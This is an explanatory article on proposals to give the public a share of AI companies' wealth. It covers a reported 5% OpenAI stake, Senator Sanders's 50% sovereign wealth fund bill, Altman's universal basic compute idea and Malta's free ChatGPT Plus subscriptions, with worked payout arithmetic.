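OpenAI's valuation has since risen, but by less than the company had hoped. By early December, OpenAI had lowered its September target of $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion and was still trying to raise $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Kitson (2026), *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. Some analysts thought the company might have to accept less.

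At $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion and pay each person about $7.35 a year. AiSeek treats that valuation as excluding the new money, while HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) treats it as including it. The difference changes the payment by about 12 cents. Paying only adults would change it more, raising it to about $10 if there were 250 million of them, as Altman assumed in 2021.

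A stake in several companies would pay more. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It also put SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, at about $1.95 trillion, Microsoft at $3.8 trillion and Nvidia at $3.6 trillion. The last row of the table adds Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which together were worth roughly $8 trillion in early 2026.

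| Companies | Combined value | Value of 5% | Per person | Yearly payment at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| OpenAI, December 2026 target | $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX | $4.95 trillion | $248 billion | $728 | $29 |
| Those three, Microsoft, Nvidia | $12.35 trillion | $618 billion | $1,816 | $73 |
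| Those five, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | About $20 trillion | About $1 trillion | About $2,900 | About $120 |

Even the stake in the last row would pay only $10 a month, and some of that would come from businesses other than AI, such as SpaceX's rocket launches and Amazon's grocery sales. A 50% stake in all eight companies, the share Senator Sanders wanted from leading AI companies, would pay about $1,200 a year, the same as Alaska's 2026 dividend.

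All these figures assume that the public gets its shares free. If the government instead borrowed $62.5 billion at 4.5% interest to buy 5% of OpenAI, it would owe $2.8 billion a year in interest, more than the $2.5 billion the fund would pay out. The purchase would make the country richer only if the shares returned more than the interest rate.

### How large a fund would a basic income need?

Paying $1,000 a month to 340 million people would cost $4.08 trillion a year. A fund that pays out 4% of its value each year would need $102 trillion to cover that, or $300,000 per person. That is about three times what the United States produces in a year, and more than the American stock market, which was worth roughly $70 trillion at the start of 2026. The fund would need $82 trillion at a 5% payout, or $136 trillion at Norway's 3%.

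To support those payments by itself, a 5% stake in OpenAI would have to become about 1,600 times more valuable. The company would then be worth around $2,000 trillion, or 60 times current US output. A 5% stake in all eight companies would need to grow about 100-fold. At 7% a year after inflation, roughly what American shares have returned over the long run, this would take 68 years if the fund reinvested everything. If it paid out 4% every year, it would take more than 150 years. With returns of 20% a year and no payouts, it would take about 25 years.

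A 50% stake in the eight companies would need to grow only tenfold, which would take 34 years at 7%. A government could also build the fund gradually by saving $1 trillion a year, about 3% of current output. If the fund earned 5% after inflation, it would reach $102 trillion in about 37 years, provided it paid nothing out before then, which most politicians would find hard to accept.

AI might, however, bring growth far beyond anything in the historical record. If these companies' value rose a hundredfold, the fund would pay everyone $12,000 a year in today's money. That would do a great deal to keep people out of poverty, but much less to keep them from falling behind the owners of AI, which was Altman's complaint about fixed payments.

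Dividing both sides of the formula by national output shows why:

payments as a share of output = stake × (company value ÷ output) × payout rate

The eight companies are worth about 0.6 times US output. At a 4% payout rate, a 5% stake in them would pay out about 0.12% of output, or 0.6% if AI raised their value to three times output. Giving everyone $12,000 today would take about 12% of output. To pay out that share, the fund would have to own all eight companies outright, even after their value had risen to three times output.

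### Depending on AI companies

Alaska and Norway turned oil money into thousands of investments, so their funds could survive a long slump in the oil price. A fund that kept its AI shares would have most of its wealth in one industry. OpenAI's proposal for "diversified, long-term assets" avoids this in principle. But if AI companies started the fund by giving it shares, it could diversify only by selling them, and citizens would miss some of the gains if those companies boomed. Diversifying still seems wise, because the profits from AI may not go to the companies that make the models.

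Owning several AI companies spreads the risk only partly. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, and Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry, so trouble at one company can quickly affect the others. HedgeCo.Net reported that AI-linked shares fell sharply at the end of October 2026 amid doubts about whether spending on data centres would pay off. Investors had the same doubts while OpenAI was trying to raise money.

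Share prices can also change sharply within hours. Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon on its first day of trading and about $1.75 trillion by the close. A 5% stake would have lost $13 billion in an afternoon, though it would still have finished above the offer price. Longer falls matter more to people who depend on the payments. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. Averaging the fund's value over five years, as Alaska does, would have slowed the cuts to a dividend but not prevented them.

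Another problem is that OpenAI loses so much money that it is unlikely to pay dividends soon. It had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in a single quarter, according to Kitson, although it expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and three times that in 2027. A fund that owned only OpenAI shares would therefore have to sell some each year to pay citizens. Selling 4% of its holding every year would leave it with a third fewer shares after ten years and half as many after 17. Selling would also be awkward while OpenAI remained private, and the company has postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027.

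New fundraising would shrink the public's percentage too. If the $852 billion valuation in March included the $122 billion that investors put in, they received about 14% of the company. A fund that had owned 5% beforehand would have ended up with about 4.3% unless it had bought more. The fund wouldn't have lost money if the new investors paid a fair price, but a law that promised citizens 5% would need to specify whether OpenAI had to keep the stake at that level.

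Even if OpenAI became very profitable, the fund would pay each person only a small amount. If the company one day earned $100 billion a year, a little less than Apple made in 2025, and paid all of it to shareholders, a 5% stake would bring in $5 billion a year, or about $15 for each American. The fund could pay larger dividends if it first reinvested its income for a decade or two, but someone who loses a job to AI in 2028 would need the money long before then.

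## Could people be given a share of computing power instead?

OpenAI could hand out computing power even while it had no profits to share. How much people gained would depend on whether they got a fixed quantity or a share of a growing total, and on whether they could sell it.

### A slice of GPT-7

Altman introduced universal basic compute tentatively in May 2024, when a host of the All-In podcast asked him about jobs and basic income. He wondered whether the future looked more like "universal basic compute than universal basic income", according to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*. Everybody would get a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. Around the same time, he told a Stanford audience that sharing compute more fairly around the world would become increasingly important, according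 to Stanford eCorner's *Global and Equitable AI Access* (2024).

Altman put figures on the idea when he talked to Theo Von in July 2025. AI companies measure what they sell in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and an English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Moneywise's *Sam Altman wants 'universal extreme wealth' for all Americans* describes his example, in which the world produces 20 quintillion tokens a year. Twelve quintillion would go to the market as usual, and 8 billion people would split the other 8 quintillion equally, to use, sell or pool. Altman said this came to a trillion tokens each, but it is a billion, as Moneywise points out. A trillion each would require 400 times the total output he assumed. He called the proposal a "crazy idea", and in the same conversation said he was still "kind of excited" about basic income.

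A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, which would take someone nearly six years to read nonstop. Nobody would use that many by chatting, so the tokens would be useful mainly for running AI agents on long tasks, or for selling.

The tokens might not sell for much, though. At $1 per million tokens, each person's billion would be worth $1,000 a year, but everyone's together would be worth $8 trillion, more than 200 times the revenue OpenAI expects in 2026. If OpenAI instead gave away 40% of what it sells this year, at the same prices, the gift would be worth $14 billion, which is $1.75 for each person on Earth, or about $41 each if only Americans received it. That $41 is more than the $7 a year from a 5% stake in the company, but giving away 40% of sales is also a far bigger claim on the company.

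### What falling prices do to an allotment

A government could promise people a fixed number of tokens, a fixed fraction of all AI capacity, or free access to a service. Altman's 2025 figures amount to a fixed fraction, since the public would get eight of every 20 tokens, however many there were. The choice matters because AI is getting cheaper quickly.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), David Roodman and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

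Suppose the government promises everyone 100 million tokens a year from one particular model, and those tokens sell for $10 per million. The first year's allotment is worth $1,000. If the price of getting the same work from other models falls 13-fold each year, it will be 1/169 of the original price two years later, so nobody will pay more than about $6 for that year's allotment.

Estimates of how fast the price falls vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold on two mathematics tests, while Roodman and Bye found that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years after a level of performance is first reached.

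| Yearly fall in price | Value at first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $1,000 | $310 | $96 |
| 4.7-fold | $1,000 | $213 | $45 |
| 13-fold | $1,000 | $77 | $6 |
| 24.5-fold | $1,000 | $41 | $2 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, an allotment would lose 90% of its value in two years. An allotment from a brand-new model could lose value faster than the 13-fold row shows, because Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest at first, by 75-fold a year. They also caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. And AI companies are losing money, so investors may be subsidising some of the fall, as a reader, Nils Lehr, commented under their article.

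The tokens would still do as much work as before. A model that can draft a will today can draft the same will in two years. Promising people a fixed number of tokens is therefore a reasonable way to help them, but it's a terrible way to make them wealthy. That is a problem for Altman, who told Von he wanted people to own something that would "compound and get more valuable over time".

The law could promise tokens from whichever model was newest. Those would hold their value better, but somebody would have to decide which model counted, and a supplier could meet its obligation with a cheap, weak one. OpenAI argues that customers want a task done, such as reviewing a contract or fixing software, rather than tokens for their own sake. A stronger model might do the task with fewer tokens and fewer mistakes.

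A fixed fraction of capacity avoids this problem because its value depends on total spending on AI, whatever the price of a token. If prices fall 13-fold and customers buy 26 times as much, total spending doubles and so does the value of each person's share, but if they buy only 6.5 times as much, both halve. People could also use more AI as capacity grew. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so a constant fraction of it would have run 4.6 times as much agent work.

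Giving people a slice of computing power is the version closest to giving them company shares. But shareholders get what is left after the company has paid its bills, whereas people with a slice of compute would get their portion of the output first, and somebody else would have to pay for the chips and electricity.

Free access to a service has no resale value, but it can improve without a change in the law, because people get a better model when the supplier releases one. But the supplier could tighten the limits, or the subsidy could become pointless because everybody can get the same thing free. Altman told the All-In hosts that GPT-4 was still too expensive to offer to free users. Three days after the episode came out, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model of about the same standard, and began giving free users access to it.

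### Selling it or using it

If people can sell their compute easily, $50 of it is about as good as $50 in cash. Someone who wants to run an AI agent keeps it, and someone who needs groceries sells it. Cash would leave both in the same position, since the first person could buy the compute. Selling takes some effort, and a broker would probably take a cut, so the compute would be worth slightly less than cash.

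One advantage of compute over a fixed sum of cash is that it becomes more valuable if AI becomes scarce. If the price of compute tripled, a household with a guaranteed share could still run the same model, or sell the share for three times as much. The government could get nearly the same result by tying a cash payment to the price of compute.

For AI companies, giving up 40% of their output would work like a 40% tax on revenue. Suppose a data centre costs 70 cents to build and run for every dollar of AI it sells, leaving 30 cents of profit. If the public gets 40 cents' worth of the output for free, the company loses 10 cents on the dollar and won't build the data centre. The scheme could make AI scarcer unless taxpayers paid for the tokens.

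If people can't sell their share of computing power, its value to them depends on how much of it they can use. OpenAI reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. If everyone got enough for a power user, the typical person, with today's habits, would leave six-sevenths of it idle. The gap might shrink as AI agents become easier to direct, but a business owner would still have more work for them than an office cleaner would. Pooling could help, for example if a tenants' association combined its members' shares to check every lease in the building.

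### Would rich people buy up scarce AI?

Altman suggested handing out compute so that people would own part of what AI produces. Scarcity could be another reason to give them compute instead of cash, since the rich could outbid everyone else if AI ran short. Altman had warned about this before the BlackRock summit, but as a reason to build more data centres. In a 2024 essay quoted by Fast Company Middle East, he wrote that without enough infrastructure AI would become "mostly a tool for rich people". In a later essay, quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Aims to Make AI the New Internet*, he imagined a world that had to choose between using its compute to cure cancer and to tutor every student.

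In November 2026 Epoch AI still described demand for chips as greater than supply. But the price of any given AI ability has collapsed despite the shortage. Altman told the BlackRock audience, according to Rev's transcript, that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold in roughly 16 months. Anyone can also download open models, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the most advanced AI by a year or less. Rich people therefore can't do much to stop someone with a good gaming PC from using AI about as capable as the best of a year earlier.

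They can outbid everyone else for the newest models and for enormous amounts of computing. Altman expects customers to someday spend billions of dollars on a single problem. This matters most when people compete with each other. A tenant with a year-old model might get excellent legal advice and still lose to a landlord who can pay for a thousand agents to work on the case. So Altman is probably right about the most powerful AI, but unless prices stop falling, he is probably wrong about basic access.

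Altman proposed letting people resell their share of computing power, but then the shares wouldn't reliably keep AI in ordinary people's hands. If AI became scarce and expensive, people short of money would have the strongest reason to sell, and the buyers would be rich. The sellers would get a good price, so they would share in the money from AI but lose their access to it. A ban on resale would protect their access, but they couldn't sell their share when they needed money for rent.

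At BlackRock, Altman said that the best answer to scarcity was to "flood the market" and that central decisions about who gets limited compute almost always go badly. Reserving 40% of compute for the public would be such a decision.

### Depending on the supplier

The simplest objection to giving people compute is that it doesn't pay for rent or food. Weeks makes this objection and adds that people can spend cash on anything, including a campaign against whoever paid the taxes that funded it. The best reply is that public libraries don't pay the rent either but are still useful, and free AI could save a family the cost of a tutor or an accountant. Free AI would be a sensible addition to cash but a poor replacement for it.

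Another objection is that the company would be paying people in its own product. Readers raised this in the comments on Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. One compared Altman to the farm lobby, which likes welfare programmes that spend money on food. In the past, some British employers similarly paid wages in goods or in tokens that only the company shop accepted, until Parliament banned the practice in many trades in 1831. Universal basic compute wouldn't be nearly as bad, because it would come on top of wages, but a supplier could still value it at the full retail price even if it cost much less to provide.

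People would also depend on the supplier for as long as the scheme lasted. A slice of GPT-7's compute would sit in a data centre that OpenAI controls, and the company could change the model or suspend an account. The obvious alternative is for people to run models at home on their own computers, but Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI*, reports that Altman thinks this makes no sense.

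A government could deal with much of this by giving people credit to spend with any AI company, so that companies had to compete for it. It could also buy its own data centres and run open models on them. That would cost more up front, and the models might be slightly less advanced, but no company could withdraw the service. Altman told the Stanford audience that countries would come to see the importance of having their own AI infrastructure.

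### Malta's free subscriptions

Malta has bought AI access for its citizens, though on narrower terms than Altman imagined. On 16 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced what it called the world's first partnership to offer ChatGPT Plus, its paid subscription, to all citizens of a country. People must first finish a free online course about AI. They then get a year's subscription to either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot, according to Thian, in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*. The choice reduces their dependence on one supplier only slightly, because Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI.

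Applicants need an official digital identity account, and Maltese citizens abroad can apply too. Quartz (2026) reports that neither side has disclosed the price. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States, so a year's subscription for each of Malta's roughly 574,000 residents would cost about $138 million at retail. The government presumably paid far less, since bulk buyers usually get discounts and some people won't take the course.

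Malta's scheme gives people free access to a service, not tokens they can sell or a share of computing capacity. Unlike a basic income, it is conditional, because it requires a course. The scheme could show who uses paid AI when it is free, but not whether compute works as a form of wealth.

The launch announcements describe only what the scheme offers, because people had not yet used the subscriptions. The most useful figures would be how many people finished the course, how many were still using the AI six months later, and how many of those users would have paid for it anyway. The earliest subscriptions run out in 2027. Unless the government extends the scheme, people will then have to pay or go back to a free version.

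## What have politicians and other AI leaders proposed?

By the summer of 2026, President Trump, Senator Sanders and Altman all wanted the public to own part of the AI industry. They disagreed about how large that share should be and whether the companies should have a choice. Sanders wants a law that would take half of every large AI company, while OpenAI has reportedly discussed donating 5% of itself. As of early December, there was no sign that any AI company had handed over shares or that Congress had voted on the idea.

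### From a private suggestion to Trump's support

Altman reportedly suggested a government stake to Trump in early 2025, more than a year before his interview with The Atlantic. The news site NOTUS reported this from three anonymous sources, according to a summary by investingLive (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) puts the first approach in early 2026, but it also describes the talks as more than a year old, so 2025 seems more likely. If so, Altman was privately promoting public ownership before he told Theo Von about it in July 2025.

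Trump was already interested in state investment. In February 2025 he signed an executive order calling for a national sovereign wealth fund, though it didn't give AI as a reason, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. That August his administration took a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* notes that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, amid a broad rally in chip stocks. The government got its Intel shares under a law that subsidises chip factories, but there is no equivalent subsidy to give AI labs in exchange for their shares.

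Trump backed a public stake in AI on 5 June 2026. He told reporters on Air Force One that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" and that AI executives would visit the White House to discuss it, "probably next week" (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*). The candidates included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Trump still liked the idea on 22 June, when TechRadar published his claim that it would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

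None of these remarks committed him to much. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* quotes him talking about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", but he didn't name a percentage or explain how anyone would get paid.

### Altman's meeting with Sanders

Sanders outlined his own plan in a Senate speech on 1 June. Altman asked to see him, and they talked for nearly an hour in the senator's office that week. Altman called the conversation "great" but said the two "obviously don't agree on everything". Sanders's spokesperson, Jeremy Slevin, said that Altman "did not commit to any of" the senator's main requests, including the 50% stake.

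The unnamed people who told Cappelletti and Kim that Altman rejected 50% also said he wanted to work with Sanders to promote public ownership in general. This fits what he has said elsewhere, and nobody seems to have denied it.

They couldn't easily have settled on a number in between, because Sanders wants control as well as money. He told reporters that the public needed "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call. A fund with half the votes could block any decision that needs a majority. A fund with 25% would need other shareholders' votes to do so, and one with 5% would have almost no power of its own, though it would still collect dividends.

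### The reported 5% offer

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. GMA Network's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration a 5% stake, FT reports* says OpenAI had also proposed that other American AI firms hand over similar stakes, and that the story relied on two people familiar with the talks. Altman had raised the idea with Trump and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Discusses Possible US Government Stake*.

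The talks were at a "conceptual" stage, according to a description quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. Neither OpenAI nor the White House immediately responded to CNN, whose report appears in Egypt Independent's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. Axios's own unnamed source called the talks very preliminary.

The 5% figure appears to have been in circulation two weeks before the Financial Times story, when Sanders dismissed the approach of Trump and the AI executives as "5% of our profits back into the government", as quoted by Columbia Gorge News. So the talks probably happened, but "offer" is too strong a word because no published document sets out terms that the government could accept.

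OpenAI would donate the shares through a public wealth fund, according to The Next Web. The publication traces the idea of pooled donations to OpenAI's April policy paper, but OpenAI doesn't offer any shares in that paper. At OpenAI's valuation in March, the stake would have paid each American about $5 a year.

The reported plan named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, and none of them had commented publicly when the Financial Times story came out. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) had described Anthropic as "sitting it out", but that is weak evidence of a refusal, especially since the article appeared almost a month before the Financial Times story.

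Even a gift of shares would be complicated. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of the business and legally controls it, so someone would have to decide whether the government's shares carried votes and how those votes fitted with the foundation's powers. Axios expects a deal would need an act of Congress. A dividend almost certainly would, because the Constitution doesn't let the Treasury pay out money without Congress's authorisation.

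The same article suggests putting the shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. This would avoid building a new fund, but the children generally can't withdraw the money until they turn 18, and a 45-year-old who lost a job to AI would get nothing unless Congress changed the rules.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement. The signatories included every company named in the reported share plan. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal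 controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. None of the terms they describe gives the public shares.

This doesn't mean the companies had rejected the idea, since the accord dealt with a different problem. But nearly everyone who would have to provide a public stake was in the room, so Trump had a chance to announce one. On the same day, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would make it harder for a public fund to value OpenAI's shares.

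Sanders's bill was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and had no cosponsors the day after he introduced it. Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### What Sanders's bill would do

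Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It would require each large AI company to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held 50% of the company. A company with a million shares, for example, would have to issue another million. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but their percentage of the company would halve.

The government would get half of every class of share. This matters at companies whose founders keep control through shares with extra votes. A founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%, while the public fund would have 50%. The fund could then block a proposal but would need other shareholders' votes to pass one, so the fund and the founder could end up deadlocked.

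Sanders calls it a one-time tax, but the bill would tax companies again whenever they issued more shares. For each share that a company sold to investors or gave to its staff, it would have to give the fund another one. Suppose the fund already owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion from new investors:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $100 billion | $110 billion |
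| Public fund | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| New investors | – | $10 billion |
| Earlier private shareholders | $50 billion | $45 billion |

The earlier shareholders lose $5 billion and the fund gains $5 billion without paying anything. In effect, half of any money a company raised by selling shares would pass from its existing private owners to the public. Under this rule, if OpenAI raised the $20 billion it was seeking in December, the transfer would be $10 billion. The rule would stop later fundraising from shrinking the public's percentage. It would also encourage companies to borrow instead of selling shares, and make it expensive to pay engineers in stock.

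#### Which companies would pay

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts (income before costs) from AI. OpenAI expects 175 times that much revenue in 2026. These receipts include money from AI data centres, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robots, and AI models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The tax would therefore cover Nvidia and makers of networking equipment as well as chatbot companies.

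Because of the threshold, a company with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of the company. The bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control, so a founder couldn't avoid the tax by splitting the business in two. But a start-up could refuse new customers for a while to stay below the threshold, and investors would value it less because they would expect the tax.

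AI companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI business, and only that part would be taxed. Google's parent, Alphabet, would have to decide which parts of its AI-heavy search engine don't count as AI. By comparison, the US government's breakup of the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s took about two years from the settlement. The separated AI company also couldn't belong to a firm in any other line of business. Read literally, this rule would make it very hard for Microsoft to keep its stake in OpenAI.

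Companies couldn't easily avoid the tax by moving abroad. If the same shareholders still owned most of the business, or if its managers and much of its activity stayed in the United States, the law would treat it as American. A company that paid too little would owe 60% of its shares instead of 50%.

#### Who would control the votes

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, cast its votes and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the members to five-year terms with the Senate's approval. They couldn't own any financial interest in the companies, and couldn't work for them for five years after leaving. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump has challenged this kind of protection in court at other agencies.

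Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the president would choose a seven-member commission from "bipartisan names provided by Congress". Under the bill itself, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House the lists for the other three. The minority party would have to be consulted on five of the seven seats, and no party could hold more than four. If the bill had passed in June 2026, Trump would have picked the whole commission from lists written by Republican leaders.

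The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Solvency requires only that the companies can pay their debts, not that they maximize returns. The bill protects the fund's board representatives from legal challenge when they put these goals ahead of profit. Sanders told reporters that the representatives could try to stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses.

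Like Altman, Sanders wants people to gain when AI companies do well, but he also wants them to be able to make a company do less well when that would help workers. This second aim is coherent, but it conflicts with the dividend. If the fund stopped a company from selling software that replaces call-centre workers, it would protect those workers' pay but reduce everyone's payment.

### Would the fund pay $1,000 a year?

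Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since a 5% payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) mistakenly gives the payment as monthly in its headline, which overstates it by a factor of 12.

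The $7 trillion figure is harder to check. It implies that the AI businesses are worth $14 trillion, which is plausible because OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Microsoft and Nvidia alone were worth about $12 trillion late in the year. But much of Microsoft's value comes from other businesses, and nobody knows what its AI business would sell for separately. The estimate also doesn't account for the bill's effect on share prices. Investors would pay less for shares in a company that had to hand over half of all future share issues and whose board might put workers ahead of profit.

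The larger problem is where the cash would come from. Sanders says the payments would come from the companies' dividends, and under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell shares. The fund would own half of the shares, so for it to receive $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends. The companies in the S&P 500 index together paid about $630 billion in 2024. The table shows what a $7 trillion fund would collect at different dividend rates.

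| Dividends as a share of company value | Fund's yearly income | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $35 billion | $103 |
| 1.2%, roughly the S&P 500 average | $84 billion | $247 |
| 5% | $350 billion | $1,029 |

Fast-growing technology companies usually pay smaller dividends than average, and OpenAI pays none, so the first row is probably the most realistic for the early years. The fund could use its votes to push for higher dividends, but that would leave the companies less money for research and data centres. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms weren't making money yet and that some people doubted how well they would do, according to Roll Call.

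The bill wouldn't give people a right to the money either. It authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, on direct payments or on purposes such as healthcare, education and housing. Congress would have to approve the spending and could put all of it into hospitals. Alaska's legislature has a similar choice, and the state's dividend has been smaller as a result.

Sanders's office also says that if the companies fell in value, they "would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true only in that the government wouldn't owe anybody money. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue failing AI companies, which protects taxpayers, but a fund that owns half of an industry bears half of its losses. If AI shares halved, the fund's $7 trillion would become $3.5 trillion and a 5% payout would drop to about $515 a person.

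### Objections to the bill

A legal challenge would probably begin with whether the bill's levy is really a tax. Congress can impose excise taxes, which are taxes on activities such as selling fuel, if they are uniform across the country. A direct tax on property has to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable for an industry concentrated in California. That may be why the bill calls its levy an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity".

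Opponents could argue that taking half of a company's stock is a tax on property, whatever Congress calls it, or a seizure that requires government compensation. The Supreme Court ruling that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells supports payment in kind, but it gives much less support for a tax as large as half of a company's stock.

Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that Norway and Alaska, unlike the federal government, already had a claim to the resource that filled their funds. He also warns that a government that owns part of a company can't regulate it neutrally, as Leddy reports.

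Sanders answers the first point in his New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He argues that AI is also built on a public resource, because companies trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people created. He quotes Altman as saying that models learned from humanity's "collective experience" and "knowledge".

This is a good argument for sharing some of the money, but it doesn't match the bill well. Much of the training data came from people outside the United States, who would get nothing. The tax would also apply to companies that make chips and robots, whose products owe much less to other people's writing. And the argument doesn't justify 50% over 10% or 90%, a choice that Sanders bases on control of the companies.

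American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, objects that the government would have representatives with the same goals on the board of every major AI company. American competition law bars anyone from being a director of two competing firms, because the firms might stop competing. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. That doubt seems fair, because if the fund's directors at OpenAI and Anthropic both voted to delay a product that would replace accountants, it would be hard to prove whether they had coordinated or just followed the same instructions.

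Korinek and Lockwood's worry that one-off wealth taxes deter investors also applies here. Sanders might not mind slower investment, since his office quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", but slower growth would also mean a smaller fund. He conceded in his essay that a large government stake would be "complicated", particularly in companies where AI is only part of the business.

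### Taxing companies instead

Some critics think the government should use the existing tax system. Axios quoted Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, as writing "JUST. TAX. THEM." in response to the reported 5% plan. Others have suggested a levy on tokens or a fixed share of AI companies' pretax income.

The federal corporate tax already takes 21% of profits, a far bigger claim than 5% of the shares. If a company earned $100 and paid out everything left after tax, a 5% stake would bring the public another $3.95. Raising the company's tax rate to about 25% would bring in the same amount. A 50% stake would add $39.50, for a total of $60.50 including the tax, still below the 78% that Norway takes from oil companies' profits. But a profit tax collects nothing while a company is losing money, as OpenAI is, so most of what the public could share in may be the company's rising value, which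 a stake would give it a claim on.

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI, proposed a different tax change in March 2026. He would tax capital gains, the profits from selling investments, at the same rates as wages and use the money to exempt everyone earning under $100,000 a year from federal income tax, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*. Khosla estimated that people earning more than $10 million a year pay 40% of all capital gains taxes.

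This would move some of the tax burden from workers to owners, as Altman's argument would suggest. But people who already earn a decent income would benefit most. Under 2026 tax rates, a single worker earning $90,000 would save about $11,000 a year, while one earning $20,000 would save about $400. Someone who lost all their work to AI would save nothing. Khosla has also endorsed a national wealth fund, which could help people without work, so he doesn't treat tax reform as a substitute for public ownership.

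### AI leaders who still favour cash

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a tax-funded basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. He wrote that the country would then probably need "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force", as quoted by Knight. That is narrower than a payment to everyone, although he named UBI as a way to provide it.

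Amodei is less opposed to ownership than the contrast with Altman suggests. In the same passage, he mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give people their own investments, as another option. According to Axios, Anthropic has also argued for these accounts, with priority for workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. It has also proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I.", which Sanders cites in support of his bill. But Anthropic can support a fund that invests in AI without agreeing to give it half of the company's shares, and none of the quoted statements commits Anthropic to giving up any.

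Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, wants "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the answer to unemployment caused by AI. He expects work to become optional within 20 years, perhaps 10, and has said there will be no poverty and so "no need to save money", according to Knight.

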